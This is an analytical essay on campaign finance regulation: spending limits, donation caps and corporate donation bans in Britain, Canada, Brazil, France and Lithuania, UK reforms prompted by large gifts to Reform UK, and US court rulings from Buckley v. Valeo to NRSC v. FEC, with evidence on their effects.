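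The link between spending and votes also grew stronger for reasons unrelated to the limits. Britain froze licenses for new commercial radio stations from 1976 to 1980. Cagé and Dewitte compared constituencies that got a station just before the freeze with those that got one just after it. At the 1979 election, an extra percentage point of spending went with 0.3% more votes where there was no local station and 1.2% more where a station covered the whole constituency. Political advertising on radio was illegal, so they suggest the stations amplified local campaigns by reporting on them. They found a similar effect for broadband internet in the 2000s.

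Spending limits don't fully explain why campaigns are cheap. From 1885 to 1911 the average candidate spent 73% of the legal maximum, but from 2001 to 2017 only 33%. The growing number of small-party candidates explains some of the decline, but the share also fell among candidates of the three main parties. Many of their agents told researchers that they didn't have enough money to run their campaigns. The limits may still be useful even if most candidates never reach them, since their purpose is to restrain the few who could spend far more.

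### Do limits protect incumbents?

Critics of spending limits point out that the politicians who write them already hold seats. Voters usually know the incumbent, while a challenger has to spend money to become known, so a low limit should hurt the challenger more.

Most of the evidence suggests that stricter spending limits hurt incumbents. In Brazil, stricter limits made mayors less likely to keep their jobs. In Britain, incumbents did better when limits were higher, although the extra advantage to individual incumbents disappears when Fouirnaies accounts for how close the previous contest was. In Canada, a 2008 study by Milligan and Rekkas, which Avis and colleagues summarize, found that higher limits were associated with more spending by incumbents, fewer candidates and lower turnout. Incumbents probably benefit most from higher limits because they find it easier to raise money.

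A country that adopts spending limits and public refunds of campaign spending together could easily give the limits too much credit, as evidence from France suggests. French districts with at least 9,000 residents have had spending limits in departmental elections since 1990. A 1995 reform also let candidates claim back their personal spending, up to half the limit, if they won 5% of the first-round vote, as the UCLA Anderson Review explains. Incumbents in these elections became less likely to run again and won fewer votes when they did. In *Spending Limits, Public Funding, and Election Outcomes*, Broberg, Pons and Tricaud (2022) attribute this to the refunds rather than the limits.

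The objection is more convincing for very low limits. According to *Political Campaign Spending Limits* (Pastine and Pastine, 2010), a moderate limit can in theory help a challenger while a tighter one helps the incumbent. The Brazilian model leaves this possibility out because it assumes that fame only makes an incumbent's spending more effective. Once every candidate is spending the maximum, *x* cancels from the formula, and lowering the ceiling further changes nobody's chances. In reality, many voters would recognize the incumbent's name even if nobody spent anything, so a ceiling near zero would leave the challenger unknown.

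None of these studies tests a ceiling that low. As a rough test, a limit is too low if it keeps a new candidate from reaching every voter at least once. In Britain, a candidate in an average borough can spend about 23p per voter, and since 1918 candidates have been able to post one leaflet to each voter for free. A new candidate can therefore introduce herself to every voter if she can raise the money.

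### Third parties in the Canadian courts

Spending limits on candidates and parties are easy to evade if outsiders can spend freely on their behalf, but limiting outsiders also restricts citizens who may simply want to speak about politics. The United States Supreme Court has rejected mandatory spending limits as a violation of free speech, while Canada's Supreme Court has accepted them under certain conditions.

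The leading Canadian case is *Harper v. Canada* (2004). Stephen Harper, later prime minister, brought it when he led the National Citizens Coalition, a conservative advocacy group. The law let third parties spend up to C$150,000 nationally on election advertising and C$3,000 in any one district, before adjustment for inflation. Six of the nine judges upheld these limits. They agreed that the limits restricted freedom of expression but found them justified, because otherwise the wealthy could dominate the debate and keep voters from hearing other views. They thought a reasonable fear of this harm was enough, without proof that third-party advertising had changed any result.

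The majority in *Harper* also held that a limit would violate the right to vote if it were too low for a third party to run a modest campaign to inform voters. The three dissenting judges thought the limits in the case were already too low for citizens to reach a national audience. Parliament has since raised the national base limit to C$350,000.

The court struck down a different kind of limit in *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Working Families Coalition (Canada) Inc* (2025). Ontario had limited each third party's spending on political advertising in the year before an election period to C$600,000 in total and C$24,000 in any one district. Each political party could spend without limit for the first six months of that year and up to C$1 million in the last six.

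Unions, a civil society group and individual citizens challenged the law. Ontario had used the "notwithstanding clause" of Canada's constitution, which lets a legislature override some rights, including freedom of expression. The clause can't override the right to vote, so the challengers relied on that right instead.

Justice Karakatsanis, writing for five of the nine judges, held that a spending limit violates the right to vote if it gives any political actor or third party a disproportionate voice. Ontario's law let parties drown out everyone else during a year of ordinary legislative business, and the imbalance was plain from the text of the law. The majority also held that the law wasn't justified, because it restricted the right more than necessary. The other four judges would have upheld the law, but they split into two pairs that gave different reasons.

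Canada's federal limits for the election period remain valid because *Harper* still stands. The federal limits for the summer before a scheduled election also look safer than Ontario's, because they cover parties and third parties over the same months. But the court hasn't ruled on them, and a majority of one could easily shift. On the majority's reasoning, a legislature that wants to limit third parties for a whole year should probably limit parties for the same period.

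### Signs that a limit is failing

Campaigns can avoid a limit by spending before the regulated period starts. Canada's Conservatives spent nearly C$50 million in the year before the 2025 campaign, more than a party can now spend on an entire campaign. Some of this paid for staff and fundraising that the party would have needed anyway, so it is better to compare a party's spending in the year before an election with its spending in the middle of a parliament. A large jump just before the regulated period suggests that the party has shifted campaign spending earlier.

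Spending can also move from a candidate's account to her party's. In Britain, as Fouirnaies points out, a cost counts against the candidate's limit only if the material names her. A leaflet that asks the same voters to support her party without naming her counts towards the much larger national limit. If a party spent a third of its £34.1 million limit on 100 marginal seats, each would get about £114,000, roughly six times what the candidate could spend. A candidate who spends little may therefore be short of money, or her party may be paying for the local campaign. Cagé and Dewitte suggest that national parties' involvement in local campaigns helps to explain why candidates' own spending became less closely linked to votes after 2000.

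The third route is through outside groups. Each third party in Canada has its own spending limit, so ten groups with the same backer could together spend C$6.3 million, but the Canada Elections Act forbids a third party from splitting itself up or colluding with others to get around the limit. Possible signs of evasion are new groups that share donors, staff or addresses, especially if several of them spend close to the maximum.

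Brazil's threshold allows a more systematic test. If campaigns were getting around the stricter limit, parties should spend more, or more candidates should have irregular accounts, in municipalities just below the threshold than in those just above it. Avis and colleagues examined both outcomes in their appendix. Few countries have such a threshold, but observers can often compare constituencies whose limits changed by different amounts.

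Comparing each campaign's reported spending with its limit can also help show whether the limit holds spending down. If many campaigns report spending just below the limit, it probably does, though some may be hiding costs such as staff time, which auditors can rarely verify. In 2024 Labour's candidates spent on average a little over half their limit, while the national party spent 88% of its limit. Cutting the candidates' limit by a fifth would therefore have affected only the minority who spent close to it. Returning the party limit to its level before 2023 would have forced Labour to cut its national campaign by about £11 million.

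## Limits on who may give and how much

A spending limit restricts how much a campaign can spend, but not how many people have to supply the money. The minimum number of donors a party needs is the amount it wants to raise in a year divided by the most that one donor may give. A Canadian party that wants to raise C$38 million, about what it can spend on an election, needs at least 21,000 donors. A British party could legally raise £34.1 million from a single donor.

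The number of donors affects the price of power because a party with 21,000 donors can lose any one of them without much harm, while a party with one donor has to worry about what he wants. But this number is only a minimum, and it can be misleading if one fundraiser brings in thousands of small gifts, because the party may then depend on her almost as much as on a rich donor.

### Individual donors in Canada

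Until 2004, companies and unions could give Canada's federal parties as much as they liked, and the governing Liberals relied heavily on company money. A 2003 law limited individuals to C$5,000 a year for each party, and let companies and unions give only C$1,000 a year, to local candidates and associations. The Federal Accountability Act of 2006 then banned company and union donations entirely and cut the base limit for individuals to C$1,000. The act followed a scandal in which advertising firms with government contracts had passed money to the Liberals in Quebec. Parliament later raised the limit, which is now C$1,775.

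Only citizens and permanent residents can give, so a company can't, even if Canadians own all of it. Permanent residents can give to a party even though they can't vote.

Canadian parties still raise a lot of money. The Conservatives collected more than C$40 million in 2024, when each donor could give at most C$1,725, so they had at least 23,000 donors. But the limit favors parties whose supporters will give small sums regularly, and these aren't necessarily the parties with the most supporters.

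Company money can still reach election campaigns. At the 2025 election, companies and unions could pay for campaigning by third parties, within the third-party spending limits. A company can also break the law by asking its employees to donate and then repaying them. The engineering firm SNC-Lavalin admitted in 2016 that some of its former executives had done this between 2004 and 2011, passing about C$118,000 to federal parties, mostly the Liberals. A low donation limit makes this riskier, because moving even a modest sum takes many people, and any of them might report it.

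### One donor and a British party

British law lets many more kinds of donor give. The Rycroft Review (2026), an independent inquiry into foreign money in British politics led by the former civil servant Philip Rycroft, explains that individuals can give if they are on the UK electoral register and companies can give if they are incorporated in the UK. Trade unions and unincorporated associations (clubs and groups not set up as companies) can also give.

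Eligibility to donate depends on the electoral register, so a change in who can vote also changes who can give. Britons used to lose their vote after 15 years abroad. The Elections Act 2022 ended that rule and raised the number of potential overseas voters from about 1.4 million to 3 million, all of whom can donate once they register. Scotland and Wales have also let foreign residents vote in local and devolved elections, which makes those residents permissible donors.

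In August 2025 Christopher Harborne, a British cryptocurrency investor based in Thailand, gave Reform UK £9 million. That was almost nine-tenths of the roughly £10 million in donations that the party declared for July to September, and 26% of the £34.1 million that a party can spend nationally in the year before a general election. A single quarter can exaggerate a party's dependence on one donor, but Harborne had also given more than £6 million in 2019, when the party was called the Brexit Party.

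Much larger gifts followed over one weekend in September 2026, when Harborne and Ben Delo, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, gave Reform £36 million each, according to Lloyd in *Reform UK’s £72m crypto tycoon donors could face ‘enhanced residency checks’*. Either gift would cover the party's entire national spending limit. The campaigner Cathy Monaghan calculates in *Two men, 48 hours, £72m* (2026) that the two gifts together exceed what all UK parties received in donations and public funds in 2025.

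The table shows how many people would have to give the maximum to supply the same sums under other rules.

| Rule | Donors needed for £9 million | Donors needed for £36 million |
|---|---|---|
| Britain now | 1 | 1 |
| A cap of £100,000 a year on everyone | 90 | 360 |
| Canada's limit, about £960 a year | 9,400 | 37,500 |

Even the middle row would be hard for one party to achieve. An average of only 56.6 donors a year gave more than £100,000 between 2015 and 2025, according to the UK Government's *ECHR Memorandum for the Bill as introduced in the House of Lords*, which assesses the bill now before Parliament against the European Convention on Human Rights.

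Reform can't spend £72 million on one national campaign, but it can spend some of the money before the regulated year, when the spending limit applies. The next election must take place by August 2029, so that year will start no later than August 2028. If Reform kept £34.1 million for the regulated year, it could spend the other £37.9 million before then, or about £1.6 million a month for 23 months. Lloyd cites a report in The Times that the party has begun expanding its policy team from 10 to 20 people and adding 400 field agents.

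The Electoral Commission is reviewing both the level of the spending limits and the period they cover. It will make its recommendations in July 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Reform UK party’s record donations at risk under British election funds review*. Nation.Cymru's *Elections watchdog reviews spending limits amid debate over Reform UK’s £72m* reports the Commission's chief executive as saying that parties now spend a significant amount between election periods. A longer regulated period would do more to limit a donor like Delo than a lower limit for the same year, because the money could otherwise be spent earlier.

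### The Representation of the People Bill

The Representation of the People Bill, which would limit gifts from some donors but not others, passed the House of Commons on 2 September 2026, according to Unlock Democracy's *Democracy campaigners warn of missed opportunities* (2026). It has not passed the House of Lords, so its political finance rules could still change. On 26 November, Picton and Hawley reported in *Loose ends* (2026) that peers were preparing to examine those rules in committee and that the government had just proposed another 180 amendments.

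The table lists the main clauses that affect donors, with the numbers they had when the bill reached the Lords.

| Clause | Effect |
|---|---|
| 60 | Confirms that paying a party's expenses with something other than money counts as a donation |
| 61 | Bars parties from accepting donations in cryptoassets |
| 62 | Caps donations from overseas electors and people who recently lived abroad at £100,000 a year |
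| 63 | Makes parties assess the risk of donations above a threshold before accepting them |
| 64 | Stops people below the new voting age of 16 from being permissible donors |
| 65 | Ties companies' right to give to who controls them and what they earn |
| 67 | Lets the authorities confiscate a gift from an unregistered donor even if he could have registered |
| 69 | Makes unincorporated associations report smaller political gifts |

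The Rycroft Review proposed the cap on donations from overseas electors for two reasons. Parties and investigators find it harder to trace money from abroad, and it seems unfair that people who move abroad to avoid British tax on their wealth can still give unlimited sums to British parties. The review suggested a cap of £100,000 to £300,000 a year, with an exemption for members of the armed forces and others who serve the Crown abroad. It judged that the effect of foreign money was still marginal, and didn't claim that it had changed any election.

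The government chose the bottom of that range. Its cap applies to the combined total of a donor's gifts and regulated transactions such as loans (UK Government, *Rycroft Review response letter to parliamentary parties*, 2026). Otherwise a donor could lend a party £5 million and never collect the debt.

An overseas donor could also avoid the cap by moving home, so clause 62 keeps the cap in place until the end of the calendar year after the donor's return. Someone who comes back in August 2026 can't give more than £100,000 a year until January 2028. The wait ranges from just over one year for a person who returns on 31 December to two years for one who returns on 1 January.

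This rule matters for Reform's two donors. The Straits Times reports that Delo moved back from Hong Kong earlier in 2026 specifically to fund the party without breaching the new restrictions. Harborne has reportedly returned too. Both the overseas cap and the rule for people who return would apply retrospectively from late March 2026. If the cap covers both men for the whole of 2026 and they gave nothing else that year, Reform could keep £200,000 of the £72 million.

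Even then, each man could give another £36 million in January 2028, well before the election deadline. But the delay would leave the party at most seven months, rather than 23, to spend the money before the national limit applies. Ministers are also considering a tougher residency test that would require donors to show a continuing presence in the UK.

Reform's leader, Nigel Farage, says the gifts comply with current law and objects to changing it retrospectively. Westminster Brief's *Foreign Interference in UK Politics* records an objection in Parliament that parties had to comply with detailed rules that had not yet been published. Nation.Cymru's *Downing Street denies ‘enhanced’ donor checks* reports the government's reply that backdating stops people from acting quickly to avoid a new rule. This is a good reason to backdate the cap announced in March, but a weaker one for backdating any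 residency test that ministers devised after the gifts arrived.

### Cryptoassets

Under the new clause in Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026), a party would have to treat any gift of cryptoassets as if it came from an impermissible donor, and so could not keep it. If a gift were partly in pounds and partly in bitcoin, the ban would apply only to the bitcoin. The ban would cover gifts that parties received on or after 25 March 2026.

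The Rycroft Review raised the concern that parties and the Electoral Commission can't yet establish who ultimately owns such assets. It also warned that AI-assisted tools can split them into amounts too small to declare. It recommended a moratorium. RUSI's *Rycroft review into foreign financial influence and interference in UK politics* explains that this would give the authorities time to build proper rules and investigative skills.

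The ban doesn't limit how much a person who made his fortune in cryptocurrency can give, because he can sell his coins and donate the pounds. Investigators can then follow the bank transfer, but it may not show where the coins came from.

### Which companies may give

The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), which is responsible for elections, first planned to tie a company's donations to its revenue. Press coverage in MHCLG's *Tougher measures on political finance through the Representation of the People Bill* (2026) described a cap of two years' revenue. But a company can easily create revenue without making a profit. If it bought goods for £10 million and sold them for £10 million every year, it would make no money, yet after two years it could give £20 million. Somebody else would have to supply that money, which is what the rule should prevent.

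The Rycroft Review recommended using profits after tax instead of revenue, and capping each company's donations at its profits in any year. In July 2026 the government accepted a profit test based on the previous five years, according to MHCLG's *Tough new rules to crackdown on foreign money in UK elections*. A company must also have its headquarters in the UK, and UK electors or citizens must own or control most of it. The profit test wasn't in the bill when it reached the Lords. The UK Government's memorandum from that stage still refers to revenue, so the change depends on amendments in the Lords.

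A profit test makes it harder to use a shell company, but it barely limits a donor with a successful business. It may also open a way around the overseas cap. A British citizen abroad can give only £100,000 himself, but if he owns a profitable company headquartered in Britain, the company appears to pass every test the government has described. To close this gap, the law would have to count a company's gifts towards its owner's limit.

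Foreign ownership matters less under United States law. Federal law bars foreign nationals, except permanent residents, from giving to candidates or spending money to influence federal, state or local elections. A foreign company counts as a foreign national, but its subsidiary doesn't if it is incorporated and has its main place of business in the United States. The subsidiary can't give to federal candidates, but like other American companies it can pay for independent expenditures, including through super PACs. The Federal Election Commission also requires that the money come from the subsidiary's American earnings and that no foreign national take part in the decision to spend it.

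These conditions control who makes the decision more than who bears the cost. If a foreign parent's wholly owned subsidiary earns $50 million and spends $5 million on an election, the parent has $5 million less to collect in dividends. The American managers will probably know what their owner wants without being told.

Investigators can prove a breach if the owner takes part openly. American Pacific International Capital, a California company with Chinese owners, gave $1.3 million to a group supporting Jeb Bush's campaign for president in 2016. The Federal Election Commission fined the company $550,000 because a foreign national on its board took part in the decision. Under the ownership test planned in Britain, the company couldn't have given the money, no matter who made the decision.

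### Banning company donations

Canada avoids these problems by barring all companies from donating. Whether such a ban makes political favors more expensive depends on what companies were getting for their money, and some of the best evidence comes from Brazil. *The Spoils of Victory* (Boas, Hidalgo and Richardson 2014) compared public-works firms that had donated to narrow winners with those that had donated to narrow losers. When a candidate for federal deputy from the ruling Workers' Party won, his donors received extra contracts worth at least 14 times their donations. At a 10% profit margin, those contracts would have earned the firms at least 1.4 times what they gave.

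Brazil's 2015 ban on corporate donations followed an election in which companies supplied most of the declared campaign money. Its effect is hard to isolate because it applied everywhere at once and coincided with new spending limits. The ban left rich individuals with an advantage, since Brazilians may give up to 10% of their previous year's income. Someone who earns R$10 million can give R$1 million, while someone who earns R$30,000 can give R$3,000.

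Lithuania's 2012 ban on corporate donations is easier to evaluate because companies that had donated can be compared with companies that had not. *Political Contributions and Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, 2020) found that after the ban, the former donors' chance of winning a public contract fell by about five percentage points relative to the others. If donors had been winning contracts only because they were better firms, the ban shouldn't have reduced their chances. The drop is strong evidence that donations had been buying favors and that the ban made at least some of those favors harder to buy.

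France's 1995 ban on company donations left some candidates with less money and fewer votes, and it also changed how they campaigned. *Firm Donations and Political Rhetoric* (Cagé, Le Pennec and Mougin, 2024) compares the manifestos of candidates who had relied on companies with those of candidates who hadn't. Those who lost company money wrote less about their local presence and the economy, and candidates outside the main parties used more polarized language. Companies may therefore have been rewarding moderation or attention to local matters as well as buying favors, so a ban can have effects that voters dislike even if it makes policy harder to buy.

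### A British cap on everyone

Rycroft's concern about tracing foreign money doesn't justify a cap on donors who live in Britain. His concern about fairness only partly applies to them, since they generally pay British tax. But the UK Government also defends the overseas cap by saying that gifts above £100,000 can have a significant effect on campaigns, and that the rights of a few large donors must be weighed against those of voters. That argument applies equally to large donors who live in Britain.

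The Liberal Democrats proposed a general cap, but the government voted it down, according to the party's *Lib Dems warn Burnham must “walk the walk” on cleaning up politics*. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption wants a general cap and much tighter spending limits. After Reform's £72 million, the communities secretary, Angela Rayner, suggested that a wider cap was still possible, and the government promised a taskforce on "mega-donors".

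A simple way to estimate the effect of a cap is to take each donor's gifts from a past year and remove everything above it. If donor *i* gave *g*ᵢ and the cap is *C*, the party's remaining donations are

sum of min(*g*ᵢ, *C*) over all donors

Suppose a party received £9 million from one donor, £500,000 from a second and £50,000 from each of ten others, for a total of £10 million. Under a cap of £100,000 per donor, it could keep £100,000 from each of the two largest donors and all £500,000 from the other ten. Its income would fall by 93%, to £700,000.

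According to the modelling Ryan summarizes, a broad cap would have greatly reduced party income in 2023 and 2024, with Labour and the Conservatives losing the most. Reform's income would have fallen similarly, but only in 2024 and 2025. The other parties would have lost money only if the cap had been below £100,000. Ryan warns that such models can't reliably predict how donors would respond.

The responses could be large. In the example, if the largest donor's wife, three adult children and two companies each gave £100,000, the party would have £1.3 million instead of £700,000. It might also work harder to find small donors. The model therefore probably overstates how much income the party would lose. It may also overstate how much influence the largest donor would lose, because he could run his own campaign or buy a newspaper with the other £8.3 million.

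A cap could also make it harder to start a new party. An established party has members and past donors, while a new one may need a few rich people to pay for its first staff and campaigns. Reform benefited from this kind of backing in 2019. The difficulty of starting a party is an argument against a cap only if the new party later finds broader support, because otherwise its founders' money has bought it a place in politics.

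Unions are politically the hardest case for a cap. If a million union members each pay £3 into a fund for Labour, the law could treat the money as one gift of £3 million or as a million gifts of £3. Treating it as one gift would cut off one of Labour's main sources of income, while treating it as a million gifts would leave that income intact. Nation.Cymru reports that Farage has threatened to ban union funding of Labour if the government blocks Reform's donations. A cap that one party designs alone could easily start a cycle in which each new government restricts the other side's donors.

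In 2011 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the British government on ethics, proposed a compromise in *Political Party Finance*. It recommended a cap of £10,000 a year for every donor. Union fees could count as individual gifts only if each member had actively chosen to pay. To replace the lost income, parties would receive about £23 million a year from the state. No government has adopted the plan.

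### What can replace large donations

The Committee's £23 million would be roughly £35 million today, or about 73p per registered voter. The total is half of what Reform received in one weekend. The state provides only around 10% of British parties' income, and the Rycroft Review found no public or political support for more state funding. Voters may object more to being made to support parties they dislike than to the cost.

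The simplest subsidy pays each party according to its votes. Canada introduced one when it restricted donations in 2003, starting at C$1.75 a year for each vote. Stephen Harper's government phased it out by 2015, which left the parties more dependent on fundraising. Such a subsidy favors parties that did well at the previous election. Britain's Reform UK won 2% of the vote in 2019 and 14% in 2024, so a subsidy based on the 2019 result would have given it about a seventh as much as one based on the 2024 result.

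Brazil's congress responded to the ban on company donations by creating a public campaign fund, which paid out R$1.7 billion in 2018 and R$4.9 billion in 2022. The politicians who set the fund's size were also among its main beneficiaries, and its growth shows why a country might want a fixed formula or an independent body to set the amount.

Tax credits let donors decide which party receives public money. A Canadian who gives C$400 to a federal party gets C$300 off her tax bill, so the gift costs her only C$100. The credit covers a smaller share of larger gifts and stops at C$650, which a donor reaches by giving C$1,275. It is worthless to someone who owes no tax. In France, which has the same problem on a larger scale, a rich donor who gives a party the maximum of €7,500 can get €4,950 back, while someone too poor to pay income tax gets nothing. In *The Price of Democracy*, Cagé (2020)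 criticizes this system for making the public subsidize the political preferences of the rich.

Seattle's vouchers avoid this by giving the money to residents first. Since 2017, the city has sent eligible adults four $25 vouchers, which they can assign to candidates for city office. Candidates can cash the vouchers only if they accept lower limits on private donations and on spending. A resident with no savings can therefore give a campaign $100, and a candidate who persuades 2,000 such residents to do so raises $200,000 without asking a rich donor.

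*The Effects of Public Campaign Funding* (Griffith and Noonen, 2022) compared Seattle's council elections with those in other cities. Seattle's vouchers increased total contributions by about 53% and the number of donors by about 350%. The number of candidates rose by 86%, and incumbents did worse. These effects are large, but they come from one city and a few elections, and fewer than one in ten residents used their vouchers.

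The vouchers also didn't keep large sums of private money out of the elections. In 2019 Amazon, which is based in Seattle, gave about $1.5 million to a business group's political committee. The committee spent independently to support seven council candidates, five of whom lost.

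## The United States after its courts struck limits down

Seattle could not have capped what Amazon spent on its council elections, because American courts treat independent expenditures as protected speech. Since 1976, judges have struck down limits on spending by candidates and by outsiders, on the total one donor may give, and most recently on what parties spend together with their candidates. The American rules are therefore much less strict than the statutes as written.

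Whether a limit is likely to survive depends on its purpose. The Supreme Court now accepts only one purpose, preventing the exchange of money for official acts or the appearance of such an exchange. A limit meant to make campaigns cheaper, or to give voters a more equal say, will probably be struck down if someone challenges it.

### Five rulings

In 1974, after the Watergate scandal, Congress capped donations to candidates, candidates' total spending, their use of their own money, and independent expenditure. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the cap on donations and struck down the other three. It reasoned that a donation mainly signals support, which a larger sum does little to amplify, so capping donations restricts speech only slightly, whereas capping spending directly reduces how much a person can say and how many people hear it. The Court also thought independent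 advertising was less likely to be part of a corrupt deal, since a candidate who doesn't control the advertisements may find them useless or harmful. After *Buckley*, a rich candidate could pay for her whole campaign, and a rich supporter could buy as many independent advertisements for her as he liked.

Until 2010, companies and unions couldn't use their own funds for advertisements urging people to vote for or against a federal candidate. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), a conservative nonprofit corporation wanted to use cable television to show a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries. The Court ruled five to four that companies and unions may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of candidates. They still can't give to federal candidates, and foreign nationals are still banned from spending on elections.

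Two months later, a federal appeals court in Washington decided *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. Until then, nobody could give more than $5,000 a year to a political committee. The judges reasoned that if independent spending doesn't corrupt, neither does a gift to a group that only spends independently. Their ruling created the super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on independent expenditures. This mattered more to billionaires than *Citizens United* because they could already buy their own advertisements. Now they could also pool their money with other donors' and give it to professionals who work in dozens of races at once. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the government may limit contributions to such groups.

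*McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014) ended the cap on a donor's combined gifts to all federal candidates and parties, which had been $123,200 for 2013 and 2014. The limit on each gift remained, but a donor could now give the maximum to every candidate and party committee in the country. Money also became easier to collect, because a joint fundraising committee can take one large check and divide it among dozens of recipients.

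In the latest ruling, *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (*NRSC v. FEC*), the Supreme Court voted six to three on 30 June 2026 to strike down the limits on coordinated expenditure, which is money a party spends in consultation with a candidate. A national party committee could previously spend at most $130,600 this way on a House candidate, $4.1 million on a Senate candidate in the largest state and, in 2024, $32.4 million on a presidential candidate. Without these limits, a gift to the party is a much better way to help a particular candidate.

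The table shows what one person can give through each route under the limits for 2025–26.

| Route | Most that one person can give | Can the candidate help direct the spending? |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's campaign | $3,500 per election | Yes |
| National party committee | $44,300 a year | Yes, without limit since June 2026 |
| State party committee | $10,000 a year | Yes, without limit since June 2026 |
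| Super PAC | No limit | No |
| The donor's own advertisements | No limit | No |

The law firm Covington expects the next lawsuits to challenge the limits on what parties can give candidates directly, and perhaps the limits on what donors can give parties. It also points to a dispute over advertising rates. Broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest rate, while super PACs pay much more. The Federal Communications Commission says that advertisements a party coordinates with a candidate also qualify for the lowest rate, but the government's own lawyers argued the opposite in the case. At hypothetical prices of $1,000 a slot for candidates and $2,000 for outside groups, a party with $1 million could buy 1,000 slots under the commission's reading, but only 500 if broadcasters treated it as an outside group.

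### The free-speech argument

Nearly all political speech costs money. A citizen who wants to reach more people than she can talk to in person has to pay for printing, airtime or a website, so a law that caps her spending also limits how many people she can reach. The politicians who set the cap may be the people she wants to vote out. At the first hearing in *Citizens United*, the government's lawyer conceded that, on his theory, Congress could stop a company from using its funds to publish a book that told readers how to vote. It is hard to see how a court could allow Congress that power over advertisements and reliably refuse it over books.

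The Court also rejects the aim of making voices more equal, which it called "wholly foreign to the First Amendment" in *Buckley*. Canada's Supreme Court accepted much the same aim in *Harper*. Newspaper owners, celebrities and incumbents are already heard more than other people, and a government that equalized their influence would have to decide who had said too much. The American court also does not count gratitude or access as corruption. People give money to candidates who share their views and expect those candidates to listen to them after the election. If a judge called this corrupt, it would be hard to explain why politicians may listen to volunteers.

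Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority in the 2026 Supreme Court case, argued that all this applies with special force to parties. He reasoned that a party exists to elect its candidates, so it can hardly corrupt them by helping them. Most states largely let parties coordinate freely with candidates for state office, and the majority saw no evidence that corruption had followed. It considered the remaining safeguards sufficient: the cap on gifts to candidates, disclosure, and the earmarking rule, which treats a gift to a party as a gift to a candidate if the donor directs it to her.

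According to the opinion, the old limits had also weakened parties compared with outside groups. In the 2024 cycle, political action committees raised nearly six times as much as parties, though they passed some of that money on to candidates. The concern is reasonable and close to Issacharoff and Karlan's worry about money leaving the parties. Even some supporters of campaign finance limits wanted this one removed.

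### Justice Kagan's answer

Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the dissent, accepted that parties may spend freely on their own speech but objected that a party paying a candidate's bills is often not speaking at all. In this case, a campaign had made its own advertisement and then sent the party the invoice. Without limits, a party can also pay for a candidate's pollster, office rent and catering.

She then worked out how much a donor could get to a presidential candidate through a joint fundraising committee:

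- $7,000 for the candidate's primary and general election campaigns
- $44,300 for the national party committee
- $10,000 for each of 50 state party committees, or $500,000

The donor writes one check for $551,300, about 79 times what he could give the candidate directly. The state parties can then send their shares to the national party, since transfers within a party have no limit. In October 2020, Alaska's Republican Party received nearly $2.7 million from Donald Trump's joint committee and sent the same amount to the national party that day. The national party can now spend that money on whatever the candidate needs. Because the party limits renew every January, the donor could give another $544,300 the following year.

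A candidate can promise to vote for a subsidy if a businessman gives to her joint committee. The earmarking rule doesn't stop this, because he can write the check without saying where the money should go. Disclosure makes his contribution public, but it doesn't reveal that she promised him anything in return.

The majority answered that the party decides how to spend the money, and that a donor's hope of helping one candidate isn't corruption. This is a fair objection to counting the whole $551,300 as a gift to her, but if even a tenth reached her campaign, that would be $55,000, nearly eight times the legal limit. The Court has misjudged this risk before. In 2014 the plurality in *McCutcheon* dismissed a $500,000 check of this kind as unrealistic, and ten years later both presidential candidates had committees that took such checks.

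The states' clean record is also weaker evidence than the majority suggests, because people who trade money for favors try to hide it. The study of Lithuania's ban on company donations found signs of favors in the pattern of public contracts, without proof of any particular deal. The Court's narrow definition of corruption doesn't show that donors get nothing for their money. Under that definition, the £100,000 breakfast with Boris Johnson would be acceptable as long as he promised nothing in return.

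*NRSC v. FEC* probably most helps donors who can give a few hundred thousand dollars. For donors who give hundreds of millions, $551,300 is negligible, and they can already give super PACs as much as they like.

### Did freeing company money change the states?

*Citizens United* accidentally created a good test of what company spending buys. Before 2010, 23 states banned companies from spending independently on state elections, and the ruling made those bans unenforceable all at once. The other states had no such ban to lose. Researchers can therefore compare how much the two groups changed:

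effect = change in states that had bans − change in states that did not

If Republicans' chance of winning a seat rose from 50% to 60% in the first group and from 50% to 56% in the second, the estimated effect would be 4 percentage points. A national swing to the Republicans cancels out because it affects both groups.

*The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016) applied this approach to elections for the lower houses of state legislatures. It found that the ruling raised Republican candidates' chance of winning by about 4 percentage points overall, and by 10 or more in several states. *After Citizens United* (Abdul-Razzak, Prato and Wolton, 2020) also compared the two groups and found that Republicans did better and legislatures became more conservative, particularly where companies were strong and unions weak. One would expect this pattern if company money were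 responsible, since unions gained the same freedom to spend and could offset that money where they were rich enough.

The main weakness of these studies is that the states with bans may have been moving toward the Republicans anyway. These states included West Virginia, Kentucky and Tennessee, where Democrats had long held seats in areas that were turning Republican in national elections, and Ohio, Michigan and Wisconsin, where Republicans won control in 2010 and drew new district maps. Comparing states with and without bans removes any swing that was equal in both groups, but a stronger swing in the states with bans would look like an effect of the ruling. I would therefore trust the direction of these results more than the exact figure of 4 points.

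Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021), in *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*, looked at laws instead of seats. They used trends in states without bans to estimate what each state that lost its ban would have done without the ruling. After 2010, the states that lost their bans adopted more company-friendly policies on issues that affect companies broadly, but policies that matter little to companies didn't shift. Republican gains alone should have moved those other policies to the right too, so the pattern suggests that companies gained some influence of their own.

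In *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy* (2023), Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson followed the same two groups of states for ten years after the ruling. They did not detect a meaningful effect on tax rates, tax breaks for particular companies, or tax revenue.

Extra seats matter most when they change which party has the majority. In a chamber of 100 seats, a rise of 4 percentage points in every Republican candidate's chance of winning gives the party four more seats on average. Going from 48 seats to 52 would give Republicans the majority, but if they already held 60, the same party would write the tax code as before.

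Tax cuts may also be unusually hard to win through political spending. Nearly every state has to balance its budget, so a tax cut for companies means higher taxes for someone else or less money for schools and roads. A law that makes companies harder to sue costs the state almost nothing. Companies also disagree about taxes because each would most like a break for itself. They could already lobby for such breaks before 2010.

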